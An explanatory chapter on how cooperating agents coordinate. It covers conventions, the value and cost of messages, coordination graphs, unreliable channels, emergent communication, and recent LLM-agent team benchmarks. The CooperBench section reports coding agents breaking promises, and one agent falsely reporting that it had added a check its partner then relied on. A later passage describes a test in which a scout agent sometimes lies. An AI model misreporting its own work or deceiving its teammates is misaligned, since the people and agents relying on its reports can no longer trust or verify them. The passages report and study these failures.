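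Even a role that changes behaviour may not change it in the way its name implies. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, ICML 2026) compared what designers would expect of three roles with what agents learned. In a StarCraft task with teams of three, a Marine had the role of dealing damage, a Marauder held the front line and a Medivac gave support. Hong measured "routing", which here means how strongly information about each teammate affects an agent's decision, not how messages are sent. The agents' networks control this through attention, a mechanism that gives each teammate a weight.

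With role labels and attention, the agents won 79.4 percent of their battles on average over five training runs. A plain network with the same labels won 48.0 percent, and one without labels won 46.4 percent, so labels alone made almost no difference. Agents with attention but no labels won 65.4 percent. Hong treats this drop of 14 points as the most the labels could add, because the unlabelled agents also had to share a single policy. But a shared policy learns from three times as much data, and if that helped the unlabelled agents, the labels could add more than 14 points.

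Hong counts three of four predictions about the roles as confirmed and the fourth as a tie. One confirmed prediction is that attention concentrates on particular roles much more than a plain network does. The standard deviation between the weights was 0.246 with attention and 0.055 with the plain network. However, the published average weights give 0.246 only if the calculation includes three zeros, one for the weight each agent gives itself. Agents that divided their attention equally between their two teammates would score 0.236 by the same calculation. Without the zeros, the figure for the labelled agents falls to about 0.09. Hong reports that attention was also more concentrated on two other measures, but the difference may be much smaller than 0.246 against 0.055 suggests.

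Another prediction was that the damage dealer would pay more attention to the supporting agent than to the front-line agent. It did so in four of five training runs, with average weights of 0.527 for the supporting agent and 0.473 for the front-line agent. By chance alone, at least four of five runs would match the prediction 19 percent of the time. Hong had earlier found the opposite preference in three runs and now attributes that result to the small sample. Hong also removed the part of the network that relates information about different teammates before the agent weighs it. The damage dealer then favored the front-line agent in four of five runs, giving it about three quarters of its attention on average. The roles had the same names and abilities in both versions, so a designer couldn't have predicted from the roles alone which teammate the agent would attend to.

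## When is it worth sending a message, and what should it say?

Agents that share a convention and have well-chosen roles may still lack facts that only a teammate knows, such as how far that teammate is from the ball. They can get these facts through a communication channel, which carries messages between agents without changing the task. When a designer has already defined what each message means, the agents only have to decide when to send one and what to put in it.

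Vlassis treats a message as an action that changes what other agents know. At the obstacle, robot 1 could send three kinds of message, and each removes a different uncertainty:

| Robot 1's message | Kind | Uncertainty it removes |
|---|---|---|
| "I am going right" | Announcement of an action | What robot 1 will do |
| "There is a ditch on the left" | Shared observation | What the surroundings are like |
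| "Go right" | Order | What robot 2 will do |

The announcement breaks the tie because it leaves robot 2 with only one good reply. The observation breaks the tie only because a ditch makes both going left worth less than 10. If robot 1 reported the exact width of the obstacle instead, robot 2 would have more information but still have two equally good options. The order works only if the robots have agreed who may give orders. If each orders the other to a different side and both obey, they split up or collide.

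Agents can also ask questions or forbid an action. Forbidding an action has the same effect as giving the receiver a role. A message with a fixed meaning helps only if all the designers give it the same meaning. Researchers have tried to standardise such messages, but Vlassis observed in 2003 that the two best-known agent languages, KQML and FIPA ACL, already had many dialects.

### Choosing in turn

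The lexicographic convention needs an order of the agents and an order of each agent's actions. If the agents can broadcast, they need only the first. In the version that Vlassis describes, each agent goes through four steps:

1. Wait until every agent earlier in the order has announced its action.
2. Find a best joint action that includes the announced actions.
3. Choose your own part of it.
4. Announce your choice to the agents later in the order.

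In the earlier game, three agents earn 10 if they all choose the same letter. Agent 1 can pick b arbitrarily. Once it announces b, only one joint action worth 10 remains, so agents 2 and 3 choose b too. Each agent needs to find only one suitable joint action instead of all the best ones.

Announcements also help when agents have slightly different estimates. In the earlier example, robot 1 slightly preferred both-left and robot 2 slightly preferred both-right, so robot 1 went left and robot 2 went right. If robot 1 announces "left", robot 2 only compares its own replies to left, and going left is much better. If every estimate is within e of the true value, each agent's choice lowers the best result still available by at most 2e. Ten agents with errors of up to 0.02 therefore lose at most 0.4 in total, and they don't need to set a tolerance for ties.

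The disadvantage is that the agents have to wait for each other. Ten agents need nine broadcasts, or 45 separate messages if the channel reaches only one receiver at a time. If each broadcast takes a tenth of a second, the last agent can't choose until 0.9 seconds after the first.

The role assignment algorithm described earlier requires each agent to compute its teammates' potentials, which is impossible if it can't see where they are. If the agents can communicate, each one computes only its own potential for every role and broadcasts the results, without having to wait for the others' broadcasts. Once all the potentials have arrived, every agent fills the roles as before.

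In a team of eleven, each agent now computes 11 potentials instead of 66, but the team has to broadcast 121 numbers. That takes 121 messages, or 11 if each agent puts all its potentials into one. Even 11 can be too many. In Stone and Veloso's simulated soccer, where the limit is one message every fifth of a second, a player would need two seconds to hear from ten teammates, and the ball may have moved by then.

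### What one message is worth

Vlassis shows how to put a number on a message with an example in which two agents play one of two games. Agent 1 chooses up or down and agent 2 chooses left or right. Agent 1 knows which game they are playing, but agent 2 knows only the probabilities. The table gives agent 1's payoff first:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Game A (probability 0.7) | Game B (probability 0.3) |
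|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Up, right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down, left | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Down, right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither game has a tie. The agents should play up and left in game A, and down and right in game B. The only difficulty is that agent 2 doesn't know which game it is in.

Without a message, agent 2 should go left. If agent 1 plays up, left gives agent 2 an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and right gives it 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Left is also better on average against anything else agent 1 might do. Agent 1 can work this out, so it plays up even in game B, where down would give it −1. Each agent gets 1.4 on average. If agent 1 first tells agent 2 which game it is, they each get 2 in either game, so the message is worth 2 − 1.4 = 0.6.

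The value of a message depends on what the agents already know. If game A had a probability of 0.95, agent 2 would do well by guessing, and the message would be worth only 0.1. At the obstacle, an announcement is worth 7.5 to robots that would otherwise toss coins, but nothing to robots that already have a convention.

Suppose each message subtracts c from both agents' payoffs. Announcing the game every time is worthwhile only if c is below 0.6. But the agents can do better by agreeing that silence means game A. Agent 1 then sends a message only in game B, where the message raises each payoff from 0 to 2 − c, so it is worth sending if c is below 2. If c is 0.5, each agent averages 1.5 when agent 1 always sends a message and 1.85 when it sends one only in game B.

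An agent could in principle calculate the value of sending every possible message to each receiver and send the best one. Vlassis points out that this may take more computation than the agent has available. Broadcasting everything avoids the calculation but can overload the channel.

### Weighing a message against a mistake

A practical system needs a quicker test. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes one such system, STEAM, a general model of teamwork for agents like the simulated helicopter pilots used in military training. Earlier versions of these pilots followed hand-written coordination plans and failed when something unexpected happened. Once, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another time, the commander flew home alone and left the company at the battle position.

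In STEAM, the agents commit jointly to each team task. An agent that discovers the task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant must make sure the others know before it stops. Its message also includes any information the next task requires. For example, a pilot that spots an enemy tank announces that the team must abandon its flight plan, and adds the tank's position and direction so the others can evade it.

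Announcing every such fact would take a great many messages, so a STEAM agent sends one only if

τ × C_m > C_c,

where τ is the probability that the teammates don't already share the fact, C_m is the cost of the resulting miscoordination and C_c is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because the others can probably see this and little depends on it. They do announce a tank. The others have probably seen it too, but a mistake would be expensive.

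Sometimes the agent isn't sure that the task has to stop. Let δ be the probability that it does, and C_n the cost of a false alarm. The agent then calls off the task only if

δ × τ × C_m > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n.

Suppose that τ × C_m is 5, the penalty for sending a message is 2 and the penalty for a false alarm is 4. The agent should call off the task only if it is more than two-thirds sure. If it is less sure, it can report a possible threat instead, which helps less but carries no false-alarm penalty.

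Tambe compared three teams of four pilots under six conditions. A balanced team used the full rule, a cautious team always communicated, and a reckless team sent a message only if a mistake would be very serious. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The balanced team sent fewer messages when sending them had greater drawbacks and more when visibility was poor. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions. It got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a moderately important message that the others very probably needed.

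In a second task, where helicopters transported troops, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, so the balanced team had evidently sent more than it needed to. But when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team performed badly and the balanced team still coped.

STEAM used rough values such as low, medium and high, and its designers supplied the costs. The experiments therefore support the rule when someone has chosen sensible costs, but don't test whether agents could learn them. The agents estimated τ by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things, which would be risky if their sensors differed.

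The rule also treats each message separately. *Towards flexible teamwork in persistent teams* warns that the best communication choices at the moment can harm a team's long-term goals. A robot might use up its battery on messages that are each only slightly worth sending and have no power left for an urgent one. The paper proposes that agents estimate how each choice, and versions of it that use fewer or more resources, would affect the team's future.

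### Who has to talk to whom

In a large team, most pairs of agents have little need to communicate. For example, a traffic light's best setting depends on the lights at neighbouring junctions and hardly at all on one across the city. Guestrin, Koller and Parr used this in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* to limit both computation and communication. They assume that the team's Q-value is a sum of local values, each depending on only a few agents. Their coordination graph has a point for every agent and a line between any two agents that appear in the same local value.

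Suppose that four traffic lights stand at the corners of a city block. Lights 1 and 2 are at the top, with 3 below 1 and 4 below 2. Each gives green either to north–south traffic (N) or to east–west traffic (E). Every street along the block has a score that depends on the lights at its two ends:

| Street | N, N | N, E | E, N | E, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lights 1 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
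| Lights 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lights 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If all four lights show N, the total is 13, and changing any one light lowers it. The same is true if all four show E. Lights that improve their settings one at a time can therefore get stuck at 13, although a better combination exists.

The lights can find it by variable elimination, which deals with one agent at a time. Light 4 goes first. It affects only two streets, so it needs to consider only what lights 2 and 3 might do:

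| Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4's best setting | Score for light 4's two streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | N | 5 |
| N | E | E | 4 |
| E | N | E | 6 |
| E | E | E | 9 |

In the third row, for example, N gives 0 + 3 = 3 and E gives 5 + 1 = 6. Light 4 keeps its list of best settings and sends the scores to light 3. The other lights can now ignore light 4, because the scores already assume that it will choose its best setting.

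Light 3 adds these scores to those for its street with light 1 and finds its own best setting for each combination of lights 1 and 2:

| Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3's best setting | Score for the three streets so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | N | 11 |
| N | E | N | 12 |
| E | N | E | 6 |
| E | E | E | 11 |

Light 2 receives these scores and adds the scores for the street it shares with light 1. If light 1 shows N, light 2 can get 2 + 11 = 13 with N or 3 + 12 = 15 with E, so it would choose E. If light 1 shows E, light 2's best setting is again E, for a total of 13. Light 2 sends the totals 15 and 13 to light 1, which chooses N.

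The lights then announce their choices in the opposite order. Light 1 announces N, so light 2 looks up its reply and announces E. Light 3 replies with N, and light 4 with E. The streets score 3 + 6 + 5 + 1 = 15, the best of the 16 possible totals. The lights sent three lists of scores and five announcements, and lights 1 and 4 never communicated directly. Lights 2 and 3 had to communicate, although no street joins them, because light 4's reply depends on both.

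For four lights, the method compares 22 sums, which is more than the 16 needed to try every joint setting. But for a ring of 20 lights, it compares only 150 sums, while trying every joint setting would take 1,048,576.

The method takes much more computation when an agent has to consider many others at once, because each additional agent with two actions doubles the list of scores. The size of the largest list depends on the graph's induced width, which Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr interpret in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* as the largest number of agents that have to collaborate directly on a choice. Working along the rows of a 10 by 10 grid of lights produces lists of about a thousand scores, while a 30 by 30 grid would produce lists of more than a billion. If every agent directly affects every other, the graph gives no advantage.

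The order of elimination also matters. If one central light has 19 neighbours that don't affect each other, eliminating the central light first produces a list of 524,288 scores, while eliminating the neighbours first produces lists of two. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so designers of large systems usually have to settle for a reasonably good one.

Agents can use a coordination graph without messages if they all know every local value and observe the same state. Each can then do the whole calculation itself, using a shared order of actions to break ties. With messages, an agent needs to know only the local values that involve it, and it can break ties as it likes because it announces the result.

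The agents can also learn the local values. In the Q-learning version by Guestrin and colleagues, the agents use variable elimination to find the best joint action in the next state, and exchange messages to add up their local values. Each agent then learns how far the team's estimate was from the result and corrects its own part. The method is not guaranteed to converge in general. It also depends on the sum being a good approximation. If three lights interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair of them, local values for pairs won't capture it, and the agents will find the best joint action for the wrong values.

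### Late and lost messages

All of these methods work best if messages arrive promptly and never get lost. A standard puzzle shows what can go wrong otherwise. Two halves of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but either half loses if it attacks alone. They won't attack until they have exchanged messages, but the enemy may capture any messenger.

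General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether it has arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation. However many confirmations get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

No cleverer exchange of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together or not at all. Suppose one could, and consider the case in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so this general attacks either way. To keep the guarantee, the other general must then attack even if the message is lost. But then they would attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts our choice of the case with the fewest.

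The puzzle is a special case of a theorem, given in course notes from the University of Washington, that agents can't gain common knowledge over an unreliable channel. Anything that is common knowledge later must have been common knowledge from the start. This is a good reason to give agents their conventions before they separate, as Stone and Veloso did with their locker-room agreement.

Unpredictable delays cause the same trouble even if every message arrives. Suppose a message arrives either instantly or after one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so it has to wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure, and so on. A shared clock solves this problem if the agents know the longest possible delay. Robot 1 can send "both turn right at noon" early enough that the message is certain to arrive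 before noon.

When messages can be lost, the theorem rules out certainty but not a very high probability of success. Suppose A sends three messengers and then attacks, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If the enemy captures each messenger with an independent probability of 10 percent, all three fail once in a thousand attempts. If a joint attack is worth 10 and attacking alone is worth −990, the plan has an expected value of 10 × 0.999 − 990 × 0.001 = 9. With a single messenger, it would be −90.

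Most mistakes do far less harm than this. Suppose robot 1 announces "left" at the obstacle and goes left, and robot 2 tosses a coin if it hears nothing. A lost message then reduces the expected reward from 10 to 5. If each message has a 10 percent chance of being lost, sending the announcement once gives an average reward of 9.5, and sending it three times gives 9.995. The robots can therefore get nearly the full reward without ever gaining common knowledge.

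Repeating a message helps much less if the same fault blocks every copy. In an exercise before STEAM, two helicopter companies accidentally used the same radio channels. The interference blocked one company commander's first message, and the company waited indefinitely. A STEAM leader repeats its message if it hears no reply within a time limit, which works once the interference stops. Tambe still regarded unreliable channels as a problem for future work.

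Agents also need a rule for what to do when they hear nothing. In Vlassis's broadcast algorithms, agents wait until every message has arrived, so one silent robot can stop the whole team. A designer can add a time limit and a default action, but the default may be wrong, as it was when the Clockwork Orange robot assumed it was alone.

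## Can agents work out for themselves what to say to each other?

Tambe's helicopter pilots knew from the start what each message meant because a designer had defined it. Agents that have only a communication channel and a shared reward must find the meanings by trial and error. This is hard because an agent gets no reward for sending a message until another agent reacts to it, and the other agent gains nothing by reacting until the message carries information.

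Suppose robot 1 can see whether a ditch lies on the left or the right of a path, and robot 2 can't. Both positions are equally likely. Robot 1 shows a red or a green light, and robot 2 then goes left or right. The team earns 1 if robot 2 avoids the ditch and −1 if it falls in. The table gives the average reward:

| | Robot 2 ignores the light | Robot 2 goes left on red, right on green | Robot 2 goes right on red, left on green |
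|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 ignores the ditch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red means a ditch on the left, green on the right | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Red means a ditch on the right, green on the left | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two codes work perfectly, so the robots must coordinate on what the colours mean. But untrained robots start near the top left corner, where neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

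In practice, untrained robots have slight accidental habits. Suppose robot 1 shows red with probability 1/2 + d when the ditch is on the left and 1/2 − d when it is on the right, and robot 2 goes right with probability 1/2 + e on red and 1/2 − e on green. The average reward is then 4de, so the amount each robot gains by strengthening its own habit is proportional to the strength of the other's habit.

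If e is 0.05 and the ditch is on the left, red earns an average of 0.1 and green earns −0.1. Each result is either 1 or −1, so after 100 tries of each colour the typical error in each average is still about 0.1. Robot 2's habits may also change while robot 1 is collecting this evidence.

### Two methods from 2016

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two ways to train neural networks to communicate. The agents shared a reward, and each saw only part of the situation. During training, a central program could pass any information between them, but afterwards they could send each other only short messages, often one bit per step.

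Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message as an action. Each agent's network outputs a Q-value for every action and every message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. An agent with five actions and four messages therefore needs nine outputs, rather than one for each of the twenty possible pairs. Foerster and colleagues turned off experience replay, a standard technique for learning from stored experience, because old experience is misleading once an agent's partners have changed.

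RIAL does not solve the babbling problem. While robot 2 acts at random, robot 1 earns an average of 0 with either colour, so it has no reason to prefer one.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more information by showing it how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would have changed its error. During training, DIAL's messages are ordinary numbers that pass directly from one agent's network to another's, so this calculation can continue back through the messages to the sender's network.

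At the ditch, suppose a higher number on the channel happens to make robot 2 expect slightly more from going right and slightly less from going left. The ditch is on the left:

- If robot 2 goes right and earns 1, its estimate for going right was too low. A higher number would have raised it.
- If robot 2 goes left and earns −1, its estimate for going left was too high. A higher number would have lowered it.

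Both results push robot 1 toward sending a higher number when the ditch is on the left. Likewise, it learns to send a lower number when the ditch is on the right. In RIAL the rewards of 1 and −1 would cancel. DIAL provides no such signal if the channel has no effect at all on robot 2's network, but that is hardly ever true of a network that starts with random numbers.

After training, the agents can send only bits, so DIAL converts each number above zero to 1 and every other number to 0. This would destroy any detail that the agents had learned to encode in the decimals. To keep them from relying on such detail, DIAL adds random noise to the messages during training and then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only numbers far from zero are reliable under noise, so the messages separate into two groups, one well above zero and one well below it. Foerster and colleagues found the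 noise essential for training.

### The switch riddle

Their best-known test comes from a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random and takes them to a room with only a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch and can leave it on or off, as a one-bit message to the next prisoner. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now been in the room. A correct announcement earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and reaching the end without an announcement earns 0.

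The game lasted six days with three prisoners and ten with four. With four prisoners, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, too many for blind search.

A team that never uses the switch can still do fairly well. Three prisoners all visit the room within six days about 74 percent of the time, so a team that always announces on the last day averages about 0.48. A learned protocol has to beat a baseline like this rather than zero.

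With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 games and clearly beat agents that had no switch. DIAL was fastest when the agents shared one network. DIAL's protocol was easy to read. From the third day on, the switch showed whether one or two different prisoners had been in the room, so a newcomer who found it set to "two" knew that everyone had visited.

With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best. RIAL with separate networks did no better than the agents without a switch. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL, so both sharing a network and sending errors back mattered. Agents that use copies of one network already send and react to messages in related ways, which helps them settle on one code.

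DIAL had a larger advantage when agents had to build up a message over time. In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four bits, one per step. They received no reward until the end. DIAL's agents developed a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL's failed to learn.

### Learning whom to tell, and when

Later methods also trained agents through the channel, but let them keep exchanging long lists of numbers after training. In CommNet, introduced by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus in 2016, each agent receives the average of the lists its teammates send and combines it with its own information. This exchange can repeat several times before the agents act. The average has the same length however many agents contribute, so the same network can handle teams of different sizes.

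Averaging also loses information. If one of nine teammates sees a ditch and sends 1 while the others send 0, the receiver gets 0.11. It would get the same number if all nine had a faint suspicion and each sent 0.11.

*TarMAC* (Das and colleagues, 2019) reduces this problem with attention. Each sender attaches a short list of numbers describing its message, and each receiver produces a list describing what it needs. The better the two lists match, the more weight the receiver gives the message. If three messages have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula gives them weights of about 79, 11 and 11 percent instead of a third each.

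*IC3Net* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) gives every agent a gate, a yes-or-no output that controls whether the agent sends anything at each step. The agents learn from reward when to communicate, whereas Tambe's agents decided by comparing costs that a designer supplied.

### How to tell whether messages matter

Adding a channel can raise agents' scores even if they don't communicate, though researchers often conclude from higher scores that they do. The channel also adds inputs and parameters to a network, which can help in other ways. In RIAL, for example, every agent receives its own last message as an input, so it could use the channel to store information for itself, and the score might rise even if no teammate ever reacted to the messages.

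In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) recommended testing the sender and receiver separately. A sender shows positive signalling if its message depends on what it sees or intends to do. A receiver shows positive listening if changing the message changes what it does.

Signalling is the easier property to measure. An observer could count how often robot 1 shows red when the ditch is on the left and how often it does so when the ditch is on the right. The light is informative if those figures are, say, 90 percent and 10 percent, and uninformative if both are 50 percent.

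To measure listening, the observer has to swap red for green, keep everything else in robot 2's situation the same, and check whether robot 2's probability of going right changes. A message that the sender uses is a safer replacement than random noise, because an unfamiliar input can disrupt a network that normally ignores the channel.

An observer who looks only at the messages agents send can wrongly conclude that they are communicating. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games with a communication channel and found messages that revealed the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. A single network computed both the message and the action from the same internal features, so the message reflected the action as a by-product.

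A message can also help when it reveals nothing about the surroundings. If robot 1 shows a red or green light at random and both robots go left on red and right on green, they will always choose the same side at an obstacle. A test of signalling would miss this use of the channel if it related messages only to what the sender observes, and not to what the sender is about to do.

### Agents that already share a language

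Language models learn what words mean before they interact with other agents, so they don't have to escape a babbling equilibrium. Designers are also increasingly standardising message formats, and Qi and colleagues name MCP and A2A as two emerging standards. The agents still have to decide what is worth mentioning, and they have to act on the messages they receive.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of coding agents. Each of the 652 tasks starts from a real open-source program and asks for two compatible features, but in 77 percent of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt. At the end the researchers merge the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve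 trivial conflicts such as formatting, and run the tests for both features.

They compared these pairs with a single agent that built both features and with pairs that couldn't send messages. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both leading models in late 2025, succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent working alone. Being able to send messages made no statistically significant difference to success rates for any of the five models tested, although agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

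With four of the five models, pairs that had a channel produced significantly fewer merge conflicts, so the messages did have an effect. Neither an unchanged score nor a higher one therefore shows whether agents respond to each other's messages. The agents used the channel to agree on who would edit which lines, and this often worked. They were much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values that their two pieces of code had to share, and the merged program failed.

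When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29 percent of attempts ended in a conflict, compared with 52 percent otherwise. The difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty bands, so easier tasks probably don't explain it. Pairs that avoided conflicts also sent about two plans for every question, while the others sent 1.3. Khatua and colleagues think questions are a symptom of trouble, because agents ask more of them when they are already confused.

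They read through 50 failed attempts to find the underlying causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left out key information or didn't answer questions |

In about three quarters of these failures, the main fault was in what the agents did about a message rather than in the message itself. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent's partner had relied on the report and couldn't verify it, because each agent could see only its own copy of the program.

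On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is inevitable when more features have to work at once. If two independent agents both succeed 68.6 percent of the time, each succeeds about 83 percent of the time, and four such agents would all succeed about 47 percent of the time. The actual 30 percent suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work.

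### Do newer models do better?

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the CooperBench tasks as broken. If no agent could have passed those tasks, leaving them out would raise the original 25 percent pass rate to about 35 percent. The single agent's rate would rise by the same factor, so the gap would remain.

Du and colleagues also found a way to keep pairs of agents from doing worse than a single agent. Their agents propose working rules when a problem keeps recurring, and the system enforces the rules that the group approves. One such rule requires a review and up-to-date test results before anyone merges a change that other code depends on. On 47 tasks with the same model, pairs using this system completed 28 and a single agent completed 26, while the benchmark's ordinary pairs had done worse than the single agent. A lead of two tasks is too small to show that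 pairs are better.

Enforcing rules appears to matter. In longer software projects, Du and colleagues found that the share of requirement sets agents completed was 7 percentage points lower when agents could only read the rules than when the rules were enforced. This fits the CooperBench results, where agents broke promises they knew they had made.

The benefit of a channel was also modest in simulated households. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, gave teams of two to four agents jobs such as sharing one knife or passing objects along a chain. They compared three arrangements on 240 tasks, averaging over four models:

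| How the team decides | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One planner sees everything and chooses for all agents | 48.0% |
| Each agent chooses for itself and can broadcast messages | 39.6% |
| Each agent chooses for itself without messages | 36.7% |

Messages recovered about a quarter of what the team lost by not having a central planner. The agents had trouble planning as a team. Visual perception wasn't the main problem, because removing the camera images and leaving only text didn't lower the success rate.

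One reason for such losses is that agents don't pass on the facts that matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these showed which option was right. The agents could discuss the choice before voting.

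Over 400 attempts per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models were right 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it. Groups that chose wrongly either never heard the decisive facts or stuck with the early consensus after hearing them. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models can largely overcome these failures.

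An agent that believed every report would be misled by false ones. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle find the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62 percent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5. CooperBench's agents often disregarded true reports, while these agents relied too much on false ones, so a general instruction to trust teammates more, or to trust them less, would fix one fault and worsen the other.

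### What large teams do with a shared forum

Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes kept conflicting. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because they avoided editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. The games were bad whichever model built them, so merging changes smoothly does not guarantee a good result.

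A forum is also less useful if all the agents act before they read it. In an early version of this experiment, 30 agents started together, and 18 of them created code branches with the same name. They were copies of one model in the same situation, so they made the same choice, much as agents with a shared network do.

A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents that worked independently found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. The experiment can't separate the value of the forum from the value of choosing where to look.

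Communication also uses tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. The extra tokens go into giving several agents the same background, exchanging messages and summarising work for the next agent.

### How a thousand agents proved one theorem

The largest successful teams have relied less on conversation than on a shared record of the work. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). According to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

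The agents recovered when they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of everything still to be proved. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready for work. Each statement had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same file.

A second team then reproduced the proof without this platform or a researcher to direct it. The team had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Its designers gave it 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. They told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. They gave no other advice on how to organise.

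The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A database needs only one connection per agent, whereas direct messages among 1,000 agents could involve 499,500 pairs. The database can also process many agents' entries at once without mixing them up. Carlini's agents had used text files in a shared folder for the same purpose.

Each helper wrote its proofs on its own branch and submitted them to a common version, where an automatic grader checked them. This team finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first team. It used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

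Mathematics of this kind avoids the main problems that Khatua and colleagues found. The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A statement in Lean specifies exactly what other agents can rely on, so they can't interpret it differently. The checker rejects any proof that doesn't work, so agents don't have to trust a helper's report. Most software isn't specified this completely, and passing its tests doesn't guarantee that two pieces will fit together.

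Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and the team had considerable help. It started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, a list of milestones and a newer model. No matching team worked without the database or without a lead, so the faster result can't be credited to either. The run does show that agents can coordinate on this scale with general-purpose tools when the work divides into pieces that a computer can check.

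## What happens when agents that were trained apart have to work together?

The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one model and shared a database. Driverless cars from rival companies that meet in a narrow street have neither in common, and each may have learned habits that only its own fleet shares.

Suppose many pairs of robots learn to pass the obstacle by trial and error. About half of the pairs settle on left and half on right, and every pair then scores 10. If we put robot 1 from one pair with robot 2 from another, only half of the new pairs match. The average score falls to 2.5, the same as for robots that choose a side by tossing a coin, although every robot scored 10 with its original partner.

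Self-play tests agents with copies of themselves or with their training partners, while cross-play tests agents from separate training runs together. In a game with two roles, the cross-play score of agents A and B is the average of two results, one with A in the first role and one with B in the first role. The gap between the self-play and cross-play scores, which is 7.5 here, shows how much of a team's success depends on habits that outsiders don't share.

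### Choices that don't depend on labels

This problem is usually called zero-shot coordination, a name Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The designers know the game and can agree on a general method of training, but they can't agree on strategies, and their agents don't get to practice together.

Their example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they earn what it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train in self-play settle on one of the nine because those pay more. But two agents from separate runs will pick the same lever only one time in nine on average, so they earn an average of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which would be the better choice even if it paid less, as long as it paid more than 1/9.

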